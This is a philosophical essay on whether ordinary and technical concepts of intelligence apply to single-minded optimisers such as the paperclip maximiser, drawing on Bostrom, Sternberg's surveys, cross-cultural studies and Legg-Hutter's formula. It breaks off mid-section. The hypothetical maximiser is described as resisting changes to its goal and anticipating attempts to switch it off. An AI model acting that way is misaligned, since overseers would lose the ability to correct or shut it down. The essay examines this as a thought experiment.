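# Does the ordinary concept of intelligence apply to single-minded goal-optimising systems?

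## What is the question?

A rock is clearly not intelligent, but a paperclip maximiser is a harder case. This is an imaginary machine, discussed in the literature on artificial intelligence, whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It pursues this goal superbly, working out the physics, designing the factories, bargaining with suppliers and foreseeing who will try to switch it off. Many writers on AI readily call such a machine intelligent, or even superintelligent. Other people refuse, because they feel that nothing truly intelligent would devote everything it had to paperclips, so whatever the machine has must be something other than intelligence.

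The question is whether the ordinary concept of intelligence covers single-minded optimisers. The ordinary concept is whatever competent speakers without special training track when they call something intelligent or deny that it is. Single-minded optimisers are systems that are highly capable across many kinds of task and use all their ability for one fixed final goal. The paperclip maximiser is the standard example.

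The example began as a point about safety. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it to show that a machine far more capable than people need not share their motives. He thought it perfectly possible for such a machine to have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal and resist any attempt to change it. If programmers botched the goal system, the machine might turn first the Earth, and then growing stretches of space, into paperclip factories. According to Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for AI safety research, the goal suits the example because nobody is likely to build a machine with it and because it carries little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A later wiki entry, also titled *Paperclip maximizer*, replaces the paperclips with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips,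 but the difference doesn't matter here.

### What a rock lacks

People withhold the word "intelligent" from rocks and apple pies because these things can't learn about their surroundings or form plans. If a rock turned out to learn the layout of a garden and plan a route across it, speakers would presumably start calling it intelligent, and they would be astonished by what the rock could do rather than by the use of the word.

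*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to engines. A physicist could explain what an engine is by pointing to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and then to a rock as something that isn't one. The engines have hardly any internal parts in common, but they are all engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Intelligence, on this account, also depends on the work done, whatever does it. Ordinary speakers may turn out to care about internal mechanisms as well, but it is hard to dispute the analogy's more modest point that the rock isn't an engine because it lacks a capacity.

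If the single-minded optimiser is not intelligent, one would expect it to lack some capacity that intelligence requires. By description it can already learn and plan, so the missing capacity might be the ability to drop a goal, a grasp of what the people who set the goal meant, or judgement about which ends are worth having. Whether intelligence requires the last of these is disputed. The philosophers Müller and Cannon hold that general intelligence, the kind that humans have across virtually all their domains, includes skills beyond finding means to given ends, and they look for examples in ethical reasoning. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so on his view the optimiser lacks none of them.

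Someone who refuses to call such a system intelligent might also say that it lacks no capacity, and that a pointless enough goal alone disqualifies it. "Intelligent" would then work rather differently from "engine", though a word can work that way.

### Narrow goals and narrow abilities

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone does for its own sake, but which people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. An agent's instrumental goals change as it learns more about the world. Bostrom argues that its final goals are more stable, because an agent that replaced them would stop working for the things it now wants, and so it usually has a reason to keep them.

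The paperclip maximiser has exactly one final goal but may have thousands of instrumental ones. It needs steel to make paperclips, mines to get the steel, and geology to find places to mine. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that a capable enough machine wouldn't fall behind for lack of curiosity, because if research leads to more paperclips in the long run, it can work that out as well as its critics can, and will do the research. In its first year, it might do a lot of physics, such as research on electromagnetism, and make very few paperclips.

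A narrow goal differs from a narrow ability. A narrow goal is a final goal that concerns very few features of the world, such as the paperclip maximiser's. A narrow ability is competence in a single domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a narrow ability, and Bostrom denied that it was a superintelligence partly because it was smart only at chess. Familiar machines tend to combine a narrow goal with a narrow ability, which makes the two easy to confuse. Deep Blue's engineers built it to win chess games, and playing chess was also all it could do.

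Arbital's entry separates ability from goals with a story about aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. Making paperclips would become everyone's top priority, but nobody would get worse at chemistry or forget to eat, and people would use everything they knew to do the job. The story shows that the *task* of making paperclips has room for as much ability as anyone can bring to it. A sceptic can fairly object that it doesn't show that a mind could want only paperclips, since the humans in the story still want the money for ordinary human reasons.

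The same distinction affects how we read definitions of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper from 2026, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. The paperclip maximiser does very well by this definition if "goals" means whatever a system can bring about when it has a reason to, but it has only one goal if the word means things the system pursues for their own sake.

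### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that great ability can go with a goal of this sort. He treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" might in principle have "more or less any final goal".

A mild version of the claim is easy to accept. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of two generals on opposite sides of a war who are equally skilled but have opposite goals. Bostrom's examples are more extreme. He finds it easy to conceive of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi forever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone (the region of space and time that its actions could affect).

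The "more or less" in the thesis allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complicated motives, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong begins by admitting that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!"). This objection doesn't apply to the goals about sand, pi and paperclips, because none of them refers to the agent's own mind.

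Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to given ends. Someone could accept his thesis in full and still refuse to call a single-minded optimiser intelligent, on the grounds that the ordinary English word requires more than this skill. People on both sides tend to overlook this position.

### Would not count, could not exist, will not happen

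A person who objects to the idea of an intelligent paperclip maximiser may mean that it would not count as intelligent, that it could not exist, or that it is unlikely to arise, whether by design or by accident. People often confuse these claims, but they need different evidence.

The claim that a single-minded goal-optimising system would not count as intelligent is about the word "intelligent". Someone who makes this claim can agree with Bostrom about the mines, the factories and the end of the human race, and disagree only about whether the word applies to the system responsible for them. One would settle the question by looking at how people use the word and what they mean by it.

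Someone who claims that the system could not exist is making a claim about the machine, namely that a mind with that goal would have to fall short in ability somewhere. Arbital's entry distinguishes this way of resisting the thesis from refusing to call a machine intelligent even when it is building Dyson spheres (vast structures for capturing a star's light). The entry labels the refusal "No True Scotsman", the trick of saving a generalisation by refusing to count the counterexample. That label is a little hasty, because if the meaning of "intelligent" really does exclude this machine, withholding the word is correct English.

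*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a short argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, against the impossibility claim. He argues that how many paperclips an action would produce is a purely factual question. If a system can answer it, connecting the answer to whatever moves the system's limbs creates an agent that seeks paperclips. The argument is good but limited, because an opponent can deny that answering and moving can be connected so simply.

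Part of the confusion arises because both objectors would accept the sentence "there can be no intelligent paperclip maximiser". If the refuser is right about the word "intelligent", this sentence is true in the same way as "there can be no married bachelor". Married men exist, but the word "bachelor" does not apply to them. Likewise, the machine could exist even if the word "intelligent" did not apply to it, so the sentence gives no reason to worry less about it.

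How likely such a system is to exist is a separate question. The 2024 paper follows Yudkowsky's argument with the remark that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect that anyone will. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted online in 2026, accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that realistic training, competition and self-modification could plausibly produce one. It argues that a system that has to preserve the everyday notion of a paperclip through every revision of its understanding of physics may lose out to rivals that pursue power and intelligence more directly. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it doesn't affect whether the word "intelligent" would apply to such a system, just as we know what would count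 as a unicorn even though unicorns are unlikely to exist.

Other objections are harder to classify. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic", which sounds like a judgement of likelihood. It argues that the scenarios assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas evolved intelligence is thoroughly value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. If this is true only of evolved creatures, a machine with a different history might be an exception. If it is true of all intelligence, "unrealistic" is too weak, and the claim is really that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible.

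Defenders of the thesis also shift between different claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of proving that a hostile machine could exist and then talking as if they had shown it to be likely. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The samples are too small, and the answers too sensitive to wording, to show how common the mistake is, but the name surely encourages it, since many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. He also thinks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than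 one with human-like values, but that is a claim about engineering, and the thesis could be true without it.

### Two explanations of the refusal

Suppose someone understands all this and still says that the machine would not be intelligent. There are two quite different explanations for this.

On one account, the refuser has run into a conceptual boundary, a limit set by what a word means. Applying the word beyond that limit is a mistake about meaning, which no further facts will correct. For example, a man who knows that his neighbour is married and still calls him a bachelor has misunderstood the word "bachelor". Perhaps "intelligent" requires a minimal sense of what is worth doing, which the paperclip maximiser lacks however good it is at designing factories. If so, the refuser is using the word competently in declining to apply it to the maximiser.

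On the other account, the refuser fails to imagine the system described and pictures something else, such as a stamping press, Deep Blue with a spool of wire, or a man with an obsession who would eventually snap out of it. The refuser's verdict may be right about that, but we can learn nothing from it about the system described. Bostrom offers a reason to expect such errors. People judge differences between minds on a scale they learned from other people, so the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem very different, although their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, the old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find her attractive.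 Someone who feels sure that a clever machine would get bored with paperclips may likewise be assuming that it shares the human tendency to get bored.

But imagination can also mislead people who find the case easy. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser seems logically consistent, and writes, "We can imagine — can't we? — a machine with that goal". The "can't we?" is fair, because someone can picture the factories in detail without picturing what happens when the machine considers why it is making paperclips at all, which is where a refuser would expect the difficulty to arise. Philosophers also dispute how much conceivability, the ability to think a case through without contradiction, shows about what is possible.

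The two accounts do at least lead to different expectations. If people refuse to call the machine intelligent because they picture it poorly, a fuller description of its proofs, diplomacy and letters to suppliers should weaken their refusal. If they refuse because of what the word means, they can accept the whole description, and even admire the machine's work, without changing their answer.

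## What do ordinary speakers count as intelligence?

If people refuse to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent because of what the word means, that meaning should also affect how they use the word in everyday cases. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence about those cases. They study people's *implicit theories* of intelligence, the beliefs people already hold about what being intelligent involves, mostly by asking them.

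### Asking people at the station

Around 1980, Robert Sternberg and his colleagues at Yale approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for a train, and asked them to list behaviours typical of intelligence, "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg 1980) reports that experts and laypeople then rated these behaviours, and that in a further experiment laypeople judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions. People had a fairly definite picture of an intelligent person, which they used in judging themselves and others, and the laypeople's picture was much like the experts'.

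A 1981 paper by Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein looked for groups of behaviours whose ratings rose and fell together. According to Sternberg's *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985), laypeople's ratings yielded three groups. The first was practical problem solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem. The second was verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well. The third was social competence, such as accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and displaying interest in the world at large.

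A paperclip maximiser would do very well on problem solving, and it would talk well whenever talking helped it make paperclips. Its social competence is harder to score. It would take an interest in the world at large, since most of the world affects paperclip production somehow, and it would correct its mistakes, because failing to do so would mean fewer paperclips. But it wouldn't accept others for what they are in any sense the people at the station would have had in mind. Someone who refuses to call the machine intelligent could argue that this is the missing requirement. However, plenty of intolerant people are widely considered intelligent, so it would be strange to require acceptance of others only from machines.

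### Where wisdom comes in

Perhaps laypeople include good judgement about ends in intelligence without listing it separately. Sternberg's 1985 study is relevant because it also covered wisdom. He collected behaviours from 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and from 17 New Haven residents who answered a newspaper advertisement. Other people from the same populations then rated, from 1 to 9, how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person, an ideally creative person and an ideally wise person. Professors rated the behaviours for an ideal person in their own field, and laypeople rated them for an ideal person in general.

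The table gives the correlations between these ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and a negative figure means one rating tends to fall as the other rises. The correlations are calculated across behaviours, not across people. The .75 for laypeople means that if they thought a behaviour typical of the ideally intelligent person, they usually thought it typical of the ideally wise person too.

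| Group (number of raters) | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (30) | .75 | .33 | .27 |
| Art professors (65) | .78 | .55 | .48 |
| Business professors (70) | .51 | .29 | −.24 |
| Philosophy professors (65) | .42 | .56 | .37 |
| Physics professors (85) | .68 | .64 | .14 |

The philosophers are the only group who placed intelligence closer to creativity than to wisdom. But each group rated its own list of behaviours, and Sternberg warns that the design doesn't allow direct comparisons between occupations. Several of the people who write about paperclip maximisers are philosophers, and they may use "intelligent" in a thinner sense than other people do, but these ratings don't establish that.

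The figure of .75 seems to support the refuser. If ordinary speakers hardly separate intelligence from wisdom, a machine with no wisdom might well fall outside their concept of intelligence. But it also matters which behaviours produce the overlap, and another of Sternberg's experiments bears on that. Forty Yale students sorted the 40 behaviours that laypeople had found most characteristic of each quality into piles of behaviours likely to occur in the same person. Sternberg then used multidimensional scaling, which turns such sortings into a kind of map, to find the main dimensions along which the behaviours differed.

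He counted five behaviours that were both among the nine that weighed most in practical problem solving, on the intelligence map, and among the ten that weighed most in reasoning ability, on the wisdom map. These include having a logical mind and being able to apply knowledge to particular problems. Concern for others, fairness, being sensible, taking the long view and offering solutions "on the side of right and truth" appear only on the wisdom map, though listening to all sides of an issue appears on both. On the whole, intelligence and wisdom overlap because people expect the wise to reason well, and very little in these lists suggests that they also expect intelligent people to choose good ends.

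One end of a dimension on the intelligence map, which Sternberg called "goal orientation and attainment", fits the paperclip maximiser rather well. It covers being motivated by goals, using information for specific purposes, and seeing opportunities and knowing when to take them. Laypeople did rate being able to change direction as characteristic of intelligence, but that item concerns switching to another procedure, which the maximiser does all the time. The closest thing to an objection to single-mindedness came from the philosophy professors, who mentioned an unwillingness to become obsessed with a single theory, but as a mark of wisdom rather than intelligence.

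A smaller experiment suggests that intelligence and wisdom are also distinct in real people. Thirty adults from the New Haven area rated themselves on the behaviours and took several psychological tests. Those whose self-ratings resembled the ideally intelligent person tended to do better on a nonverbal intelligence test (a correlation of .48). Resemblance to the ideally wise person was uncorrelated with that score (−.01) but did correlate with scores on two tests of social intelligence. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the sample was small and participants rated themselves.

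### Is "intelligent" a compliment?

People might refuse to call such a system intelligent more because they disapprove of it than because they think it lacks some ability. "Intelligent" is usually a compliment, and people may hesitate to compliment a machine that would kill them for raw materials.

Sternberg's last experiment gives this idea some support. Forty adults read 54 made-up letters of recommendation, each four to six sentences long, and rated the person in each for intelligence, creativity and wisdom. Their ratings of intelligence and wisdom correlated at .94. This is so high that they may not have been rating two separate things, since a good general impression of a candidate would raise both ratings.

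People who call someone intelligent, wise or creative are describing them as well as praising them. Approval can't fully explain the ratings, because "creative" is also a compliment, yet ratings of creativity followed the other two less closely (.69 with intelligence and .62 with wisdom). Approval explains the business professors' ratings even less well. They tended to rate behaviours typical of the ideally creative person as *un*typical of the ideally wise one, although they presumably admired both.

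Sternberg's method is also a problem, because he asked about *ideally* intelligent people, which invites people to mention virtues. Someone describing an ideal kitchen knife might mention a comfortable handle, but a knife with a splintery handle is still a knife. Ordinary usage also suggests that intelligence doesn't require virtue. "A highly intelligent fraudster" is unremarkable English and doesn't imply admiration for fraud, whereas "a wise fraudster" needs some explanation.

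The fraudster example shows that "intelligent" doesn't require good ends, but those who refuse to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent may be objecting that its end is pointless. Everybody understands why a fraudster wants money. A better test of whether pointlessness alone counts against intelligence would be a brilliant recluse who spends his life counting the bricks in his town. Most people would probably call him intelligent and say that he wasted his intelligence, which presupposes that he had it.

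### Other languages

All of this evidence comes from Americans, many of them in or near one university town, and Sternberg himself says that the consensus he found is culturally limited. He refers to Mallory Wober's work in the 1970s on two Ugandan peoples, the Baganda and the Batoro. According to Mpofu, Ntinda and Oakland (2012), in *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings*, the villagers treated intelligence as essentially social rather than as a set of cognitive abilities. However, Mpofu and colleagues also say that Wober asked villagers to describe intelligence with reference to social behaviour that benefits the community. If he really put it like that, his question suggested much of the answer.

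Independent evidence comes from Zimbabwe, where Shona and Ndebele speakers described intelligence partly in terms of wisdom, social responsibility and a socially constructive disposition, although they also mentioned problem solving and educational qualifications. Mpofu and colleagues report a view among members of indigenous communities there that a person's true ability must serve a praiseworthy social purpose. I know of no plainer statement of the refuser's position, and it comes from people with no stake in arguments about AI.

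The psychologist Robert Serpell asked Chewa adults in rural Zambia, who had no formal schooling, which child they would choose from among those they knew for a village task, such as running an errand or watching a pot on the fire, and why. Their reasons drew on four notions, which Mpofu and colleagues gloss as wisdom (*nzelu*), aptitude (*chenjela*), responsibility (*tumilika*) and trustworthiness (*khulupilika*). The adults' choices predicted how well children did on village tasks but not how well they did at school.

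In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001) found four words for intelligence among the Luo of rural Kenya. *Rieko* covers knowledge, skill and competence, *paro* covers inventiveness and persistence, *luoro* covers respect and care for others, and *winjo* covers deference to elders and people in authority. When peers, teachers and other adults rated children on these qualities, the ratings fell into a cognitive group and a social-emotional group. Only *rieko* correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with school marks in English and mathematics. *Is Non-Conformity WEIRD?*, a paper on how adults judge children's competence, cites research in which helpfulness and obedience were key parts of *ngom*, the word for intelligence in the Kenyan community of Kokwet, so a machine that resisted being switched off would lack a key part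 of *ngom*.

The evidence from Taiwan is more mixed. For *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) asked people to characterise an intelligent person and then had the resulting attributes rated by frequency or importance. The frequency ratings yielded five factors: general cognitive ability, intelligence about other people, intelligence about oneself, intellectual self-promotion and intellectual self-effacement. These factors have a good deal to do with conduct but not much to do with which ends to have. The philosophical tradition is more concerned with ends. According to Sternberg and Kaufman's review *Human Abilities*, the Confucian view of intelligence stresses benevolence and doing what is right. The same review describes a 1994 study by Chen that found quite different factors among Chinese respondents, none of them social: verbal reasoning,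 nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. Sternberg and Kaufman suggest that the two studies may have sampled different groups, used different methods or taken place at different times, so it remains rather unclear what "the Chinese conception" is.

### Do these words mean "intelligence"?

The Chewa word *nzelu* may not mean "intelligence". Serpell warns against treating the two as equivalent, in a passage quoted in Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his work. He says that *nzelu* has three dimensions, corresponding roughly to "wisdom", "cleverness" and "responsibility" in English. If he is right, a researcher who asks about *nzelu* and reports the answers as views about "intelligence" has slightly changed the subject, and it would be too quick to conclude from those answers that the Chewa think intelligence requires responsibility.

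A defender of the refusal could reply that English may be the exception, and that its speakers have learned from Western psychology to treat "intelligence" as purely cognitive. But Serpell adds that Chewa speakers contrast *chenjela* with responsibility, in both conversation and literature, although *nzelu* in its full sense includes both. So a Chewa speaker can say that someone is clever and irresponsible. She could credit the paperclip maximiser with a great deal of *chenjela* but not *nzelu*, and still agree with Bostrom about what the machine can do. A Luo speaker could do something similar with *rieko*, which already extends to competence with foreign technology.

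The choice of word can also mislead in the other direction. In Taiwan the usual term for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhihui*, and *zhihui* is an ordinary word for wisdom. People there also use *zhihui* for smartphones. This is not good evidence that they think their phones are wise, especially since Taiwanese respondents describe wisdom and intelligence differently when researchers ask about each.

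Cross-cultural research therefore gives weaker support than it first seems to for refusing to call a single-minded optimiser intelligent. Many communities have a word of praise that combines mental ability with good conduct, and a paperclip maximiser would not deserve it. But the American studies suggest that the English word "intelligent" mostly isn't such a word. Even within one community, the relative emphasis on ability and conduct depends on the setting. Mpofu and colleagues report that educators in Botswana thought cognitive aptitude mattered more than socialisation for students' success at school.

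### Clever but foolish

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that "intelligence" should refer only to the kind of mental abilities that intelligence tests measure. He treats rationality, which concerns what people believe and do with those abilities, as a separate quality. If intelligence included rationality, we would have to say that a clever person who kept doing foolish things either wasn't really clever or wasn't really being foolish. Stanovich's narrower use avoids this problem because it allows someone to have a lot of intelligence and little rationality.

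This is partly advice about how to use a word, which isn't evidence of how people already use it. But it does fit ordinary speech, since people can sensibly call someone "clever but foolish". Aristotle allowed for a similar combination when he treated cleverness as skill at reaching any end, good or bad.

Still, the comparison with clever fools doesn't quite settle the case of the paperclip maximiser. A physicist who loses his savings in an obvious swindle is foolish by his own standards, because he wanted to keep the money. The maximiser never fails by its own standards, since it believes what the evidence supports and does what will produce the most paperclips. If it is foolish at all, its folly lies entirely in what it wants. Someone could accept Stanovich's distinction and still insist that this deeper kind of folly is different, but they would need to explain why it should count against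 intelligence when the more familiar kind doesn't.

### Typical features and required features

The studies have a more basic limitation, which affects both sides. They show what people expect of intelligent people, which may differ from what something must have to be intelligent. A penguin is a poor example of a bird because it can't fly, but it is still a bird. Similarly, something may be intelligent without showing interest in the world or getting on with others.

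Sternberg follows the psychologist Ulric Neisser in thinking that people count someone as intelligent to the extent that he or she resembles a prototype, an imagined ideal case, rather than by checking a strict list of requirements. If that is right, the comparison with "bachelor" doesn't help the refuser. Being married rules a man out as a bachelor whatever his other qualities, but strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another when people compare someone with a prototype. The maximiser's extraordinary problem solving could then outweigh its lack of fellow feeling.

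The letters of recommendation seem to confirm this. Sternberg predicted each candidate's intelligence rating by averaging how characteristic the behaviours in the letter were of an ideally intelligent person, and the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .89. When behaviours are averaged, no single one automatically disqualifies a candidate. But the experiment wasn't designed to detect a disqualifying flaw. That would require a letter describing someone with every intellectual gift and such a flaw, and the sample letters Sternberg prints are nothing like that. The woman in one of them, Doris, is about as single-minded as the printed examples get. She is motivated by goals, thinks quickly and is "totally absorbed in study", which is a respectable pursuit.

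People's beliefs about intelligence may also be wrong, or at least may not determine what the word refers to. In a later handbook chapter, *The Concept of Intelligence*, Sternberg (2012) distinguishes folk theories of intelligence from what intelligence actually is, which he says no one knows for certain. People held mistaken theories about gold for centuries and still talked about gold. If "intelligence" works the same way, surveying opinions can't establish whether the maximiser qualifies.

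Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) treats "intelligence" as shorthand for abilities that tend to go together. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" sums up many claims about lifting, boxing and grip, and "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" likewise sums up claims about arithmetic, riddles and reading. The shorthand is useful because the abilities correlate. For example, verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at .72. These abilities are all things a person can do, so the maximiser has them too.

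One blogger chose this bundle of traits, though, and the people at the railway station included social competence in theirs. These traits occur together in humans often enough that speakers have rarely had to decide which of them the word "intelligence" depends on. A paperclip maximiser would have some of them without the others. Ordinary usage may not settle whether such a system is intelligent, in which case both the person who applies the word and the person who refuses to are extending the concept rather than following it.

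That possibility deserves to be taken seriously because the concept has been extended before. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) points out that it came from comparisons among human beings, and that people later stretched it to cover other animals and then machines. He also argues that a tool has only the intelligence of whoever designed or uses it, and that an AI is a tool in this sense unless it is an artificial organism. This is a reason to deny that the paperclip maximiser is intelligent, but it applies equally to a machine devoted to curing malaria.

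### An experiment that would help

Participants in Sternberg's studies judged human beings, as did those who rated children in Kenya and Zambia. To learn whether ordinary speakers count single-minded optimisers as intelligent, researchers would have to describe some to them. The main difficulty would be making sure that people who refused to call the systems intelligent were not doing so for reasons unrelated to their concept of intelligence.

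Suppose that participants read about agents with the same abilities but different ultimate goals. Every agent learns new sciences, negotiates, predicts how people will react and revises its plans when they fail. Some participants read about an agent that wants only paperclips, a narrow and pointless goal, and others about one that wants only to eliminate malaria, which is narrow but worthwhile. Other versions give the agent a wide range of worthwhile goals or a wide range of pointless ones. If people deny that the paperclip agent is intelligent because its goal is narrow, they should also deny that the malaria agent is. If they object to the goal's pointlessness instead, they should call the malaria agent intelligent, but not the agent with many pointless goals.

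Half the participants should read about a machine and half about a person with the same obsession with paperclips. Some people won't call any machine intelligent, perhaps for Bruiger's reason, and without this comparison their answers would seem to be about the obsession. The comparison would also show whether speakers hold machines to a different standard.

The study should also vary the length of the description, giving some participants two sentences and others two pages with examples of the agent's proofs and letters to suppliers. All participants should then answer factual questions about the agent, such as whether it would study poetry if that led to more paperclips. Anyone who answers no has pictured a stupider machine than the one described, and the researchers should analyse that person's verdict separately. If most refusals to call the agent intelligent come from these participants,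 or if refusals become less common as the description gets longer, poor imagination is the more likely explanation.

Participants should be asked whether the agent is intelligent, whether it is clever, whether it is wise, and whether there is any task it would do badly because of what it wants. They could then judge how contradictory "It is highly intelligent, but all it wants is paperclips" sounds compared with "He is a bachelor, but he is married". Someone who denies that the agent is intelligent and finds the two sentences equally absurd is treating a limit on what an intelligent agent can want as part of the word's meaning. Someone who calls the agent clever but not intelligent, and can name nothing it would do badly, may be using "intelligent" much as a Chewa speaker uses *nzelu*.

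## Do technical definitions of intelligence include single-minded optimisers?

Most writers on AI simply state what they will mean by "intelligence". A paperclip maximiser easily counts as intelligent under most of these definitions. Under the best-known mathematical definition, however, it can score not much higher than a rock.

### Choosing a meaning

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, but only "for our purposes". The maximiser is described as having these skills, so it is intelligent in this sense by definition.

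Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality, a word some philosophers use for something more demanding. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would rather have agonising surgery next Tuesday than stub his toe on Wednesday, although he will mind the surgery as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks us to agree only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, since he might plan flawlessly.

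Bostrom is asking readers to accept this usage, and a reader who would ordinarily call the man a bit dim could refuse. He asks because he wants to work out what different kinds of system would do, and a system that fails every standard of good sense may still be very powerful.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and as beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. By these definitions, the paperclip maximiser would be extremely intelligent and not at all beneficial. Read literally, the definition of intelligence is too broad, because a thermostat that nearly always keeps a room at 20 degrees, its only objective, would rank above a physicist who fails to solve most of the problems she works on.

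Armstrong's criterion in *General purpose intelligence* excludes the thermostat by requiring that an agent be able to achieve its goals in varied and general situations, regardless of what goes on inside it. He concedes that "intelligence", as people generally use it, has too many connotations, and that "efficiency" would be a better term. He keeps phrases like "intelligent agent" only because they are well established, and treats "efficient agent" and "superefficient algorithm" as synonyms for the usual terms. Hardly anyone who refuses to call the paperclip maximiser intelligent would also refuse to call it efficient.

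These three definitions are stipulations and don't claim to report how people ordinarily talk. Chemists call baking soda a salt, but that doesn't make cooks wrong to distinguish it from salt. Likewise, Bostrom's definition doesn't show that someone who refuses to call a single-minded optimiser intelligent is misusing English, nor can that person refute the definition by citing ordinary usage. Some critics say that writers on AI start with the stipulated sense and shift to a wider one, but they are objecting to careless use of the definition.

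### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007) were more ambitious in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from everyday talk about a friend who got an A in calculus and a cat that has learnt to hide when it hears the word "vet". They then take ten expert definitions of human intelligence, extract their common features, and conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition is not a pure stipulation, because they think it captures machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense", and that claim could be wrong.

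In the second half of their work, they express the sentence mathematically. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

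The score of an agent is then

score of π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's *policy*, a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could specify and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. It averages over chance outcomes, so lucky results have little effect on it. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note for each "yes". In the thirteenth round, without warning, he will shoot anyone who says "yes". A player not intelligent enough to notice that "yes" earns money might say "no" and survive by "dumb luck".

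K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A few lines of code can print a string of a trillion zeros, while a random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify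 the weights.

Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the weighting also makes an agent's score depend almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A world with mines, suppliers and safety inspectors probably takes a fairly long program to describe. If so, the achievements that make the paperclip maximiser impressive would hardly affect its score, which would come mostly from toy problems.

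### Three invented environments

Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the highest possible score is 0.875. The figures in the table are invented.

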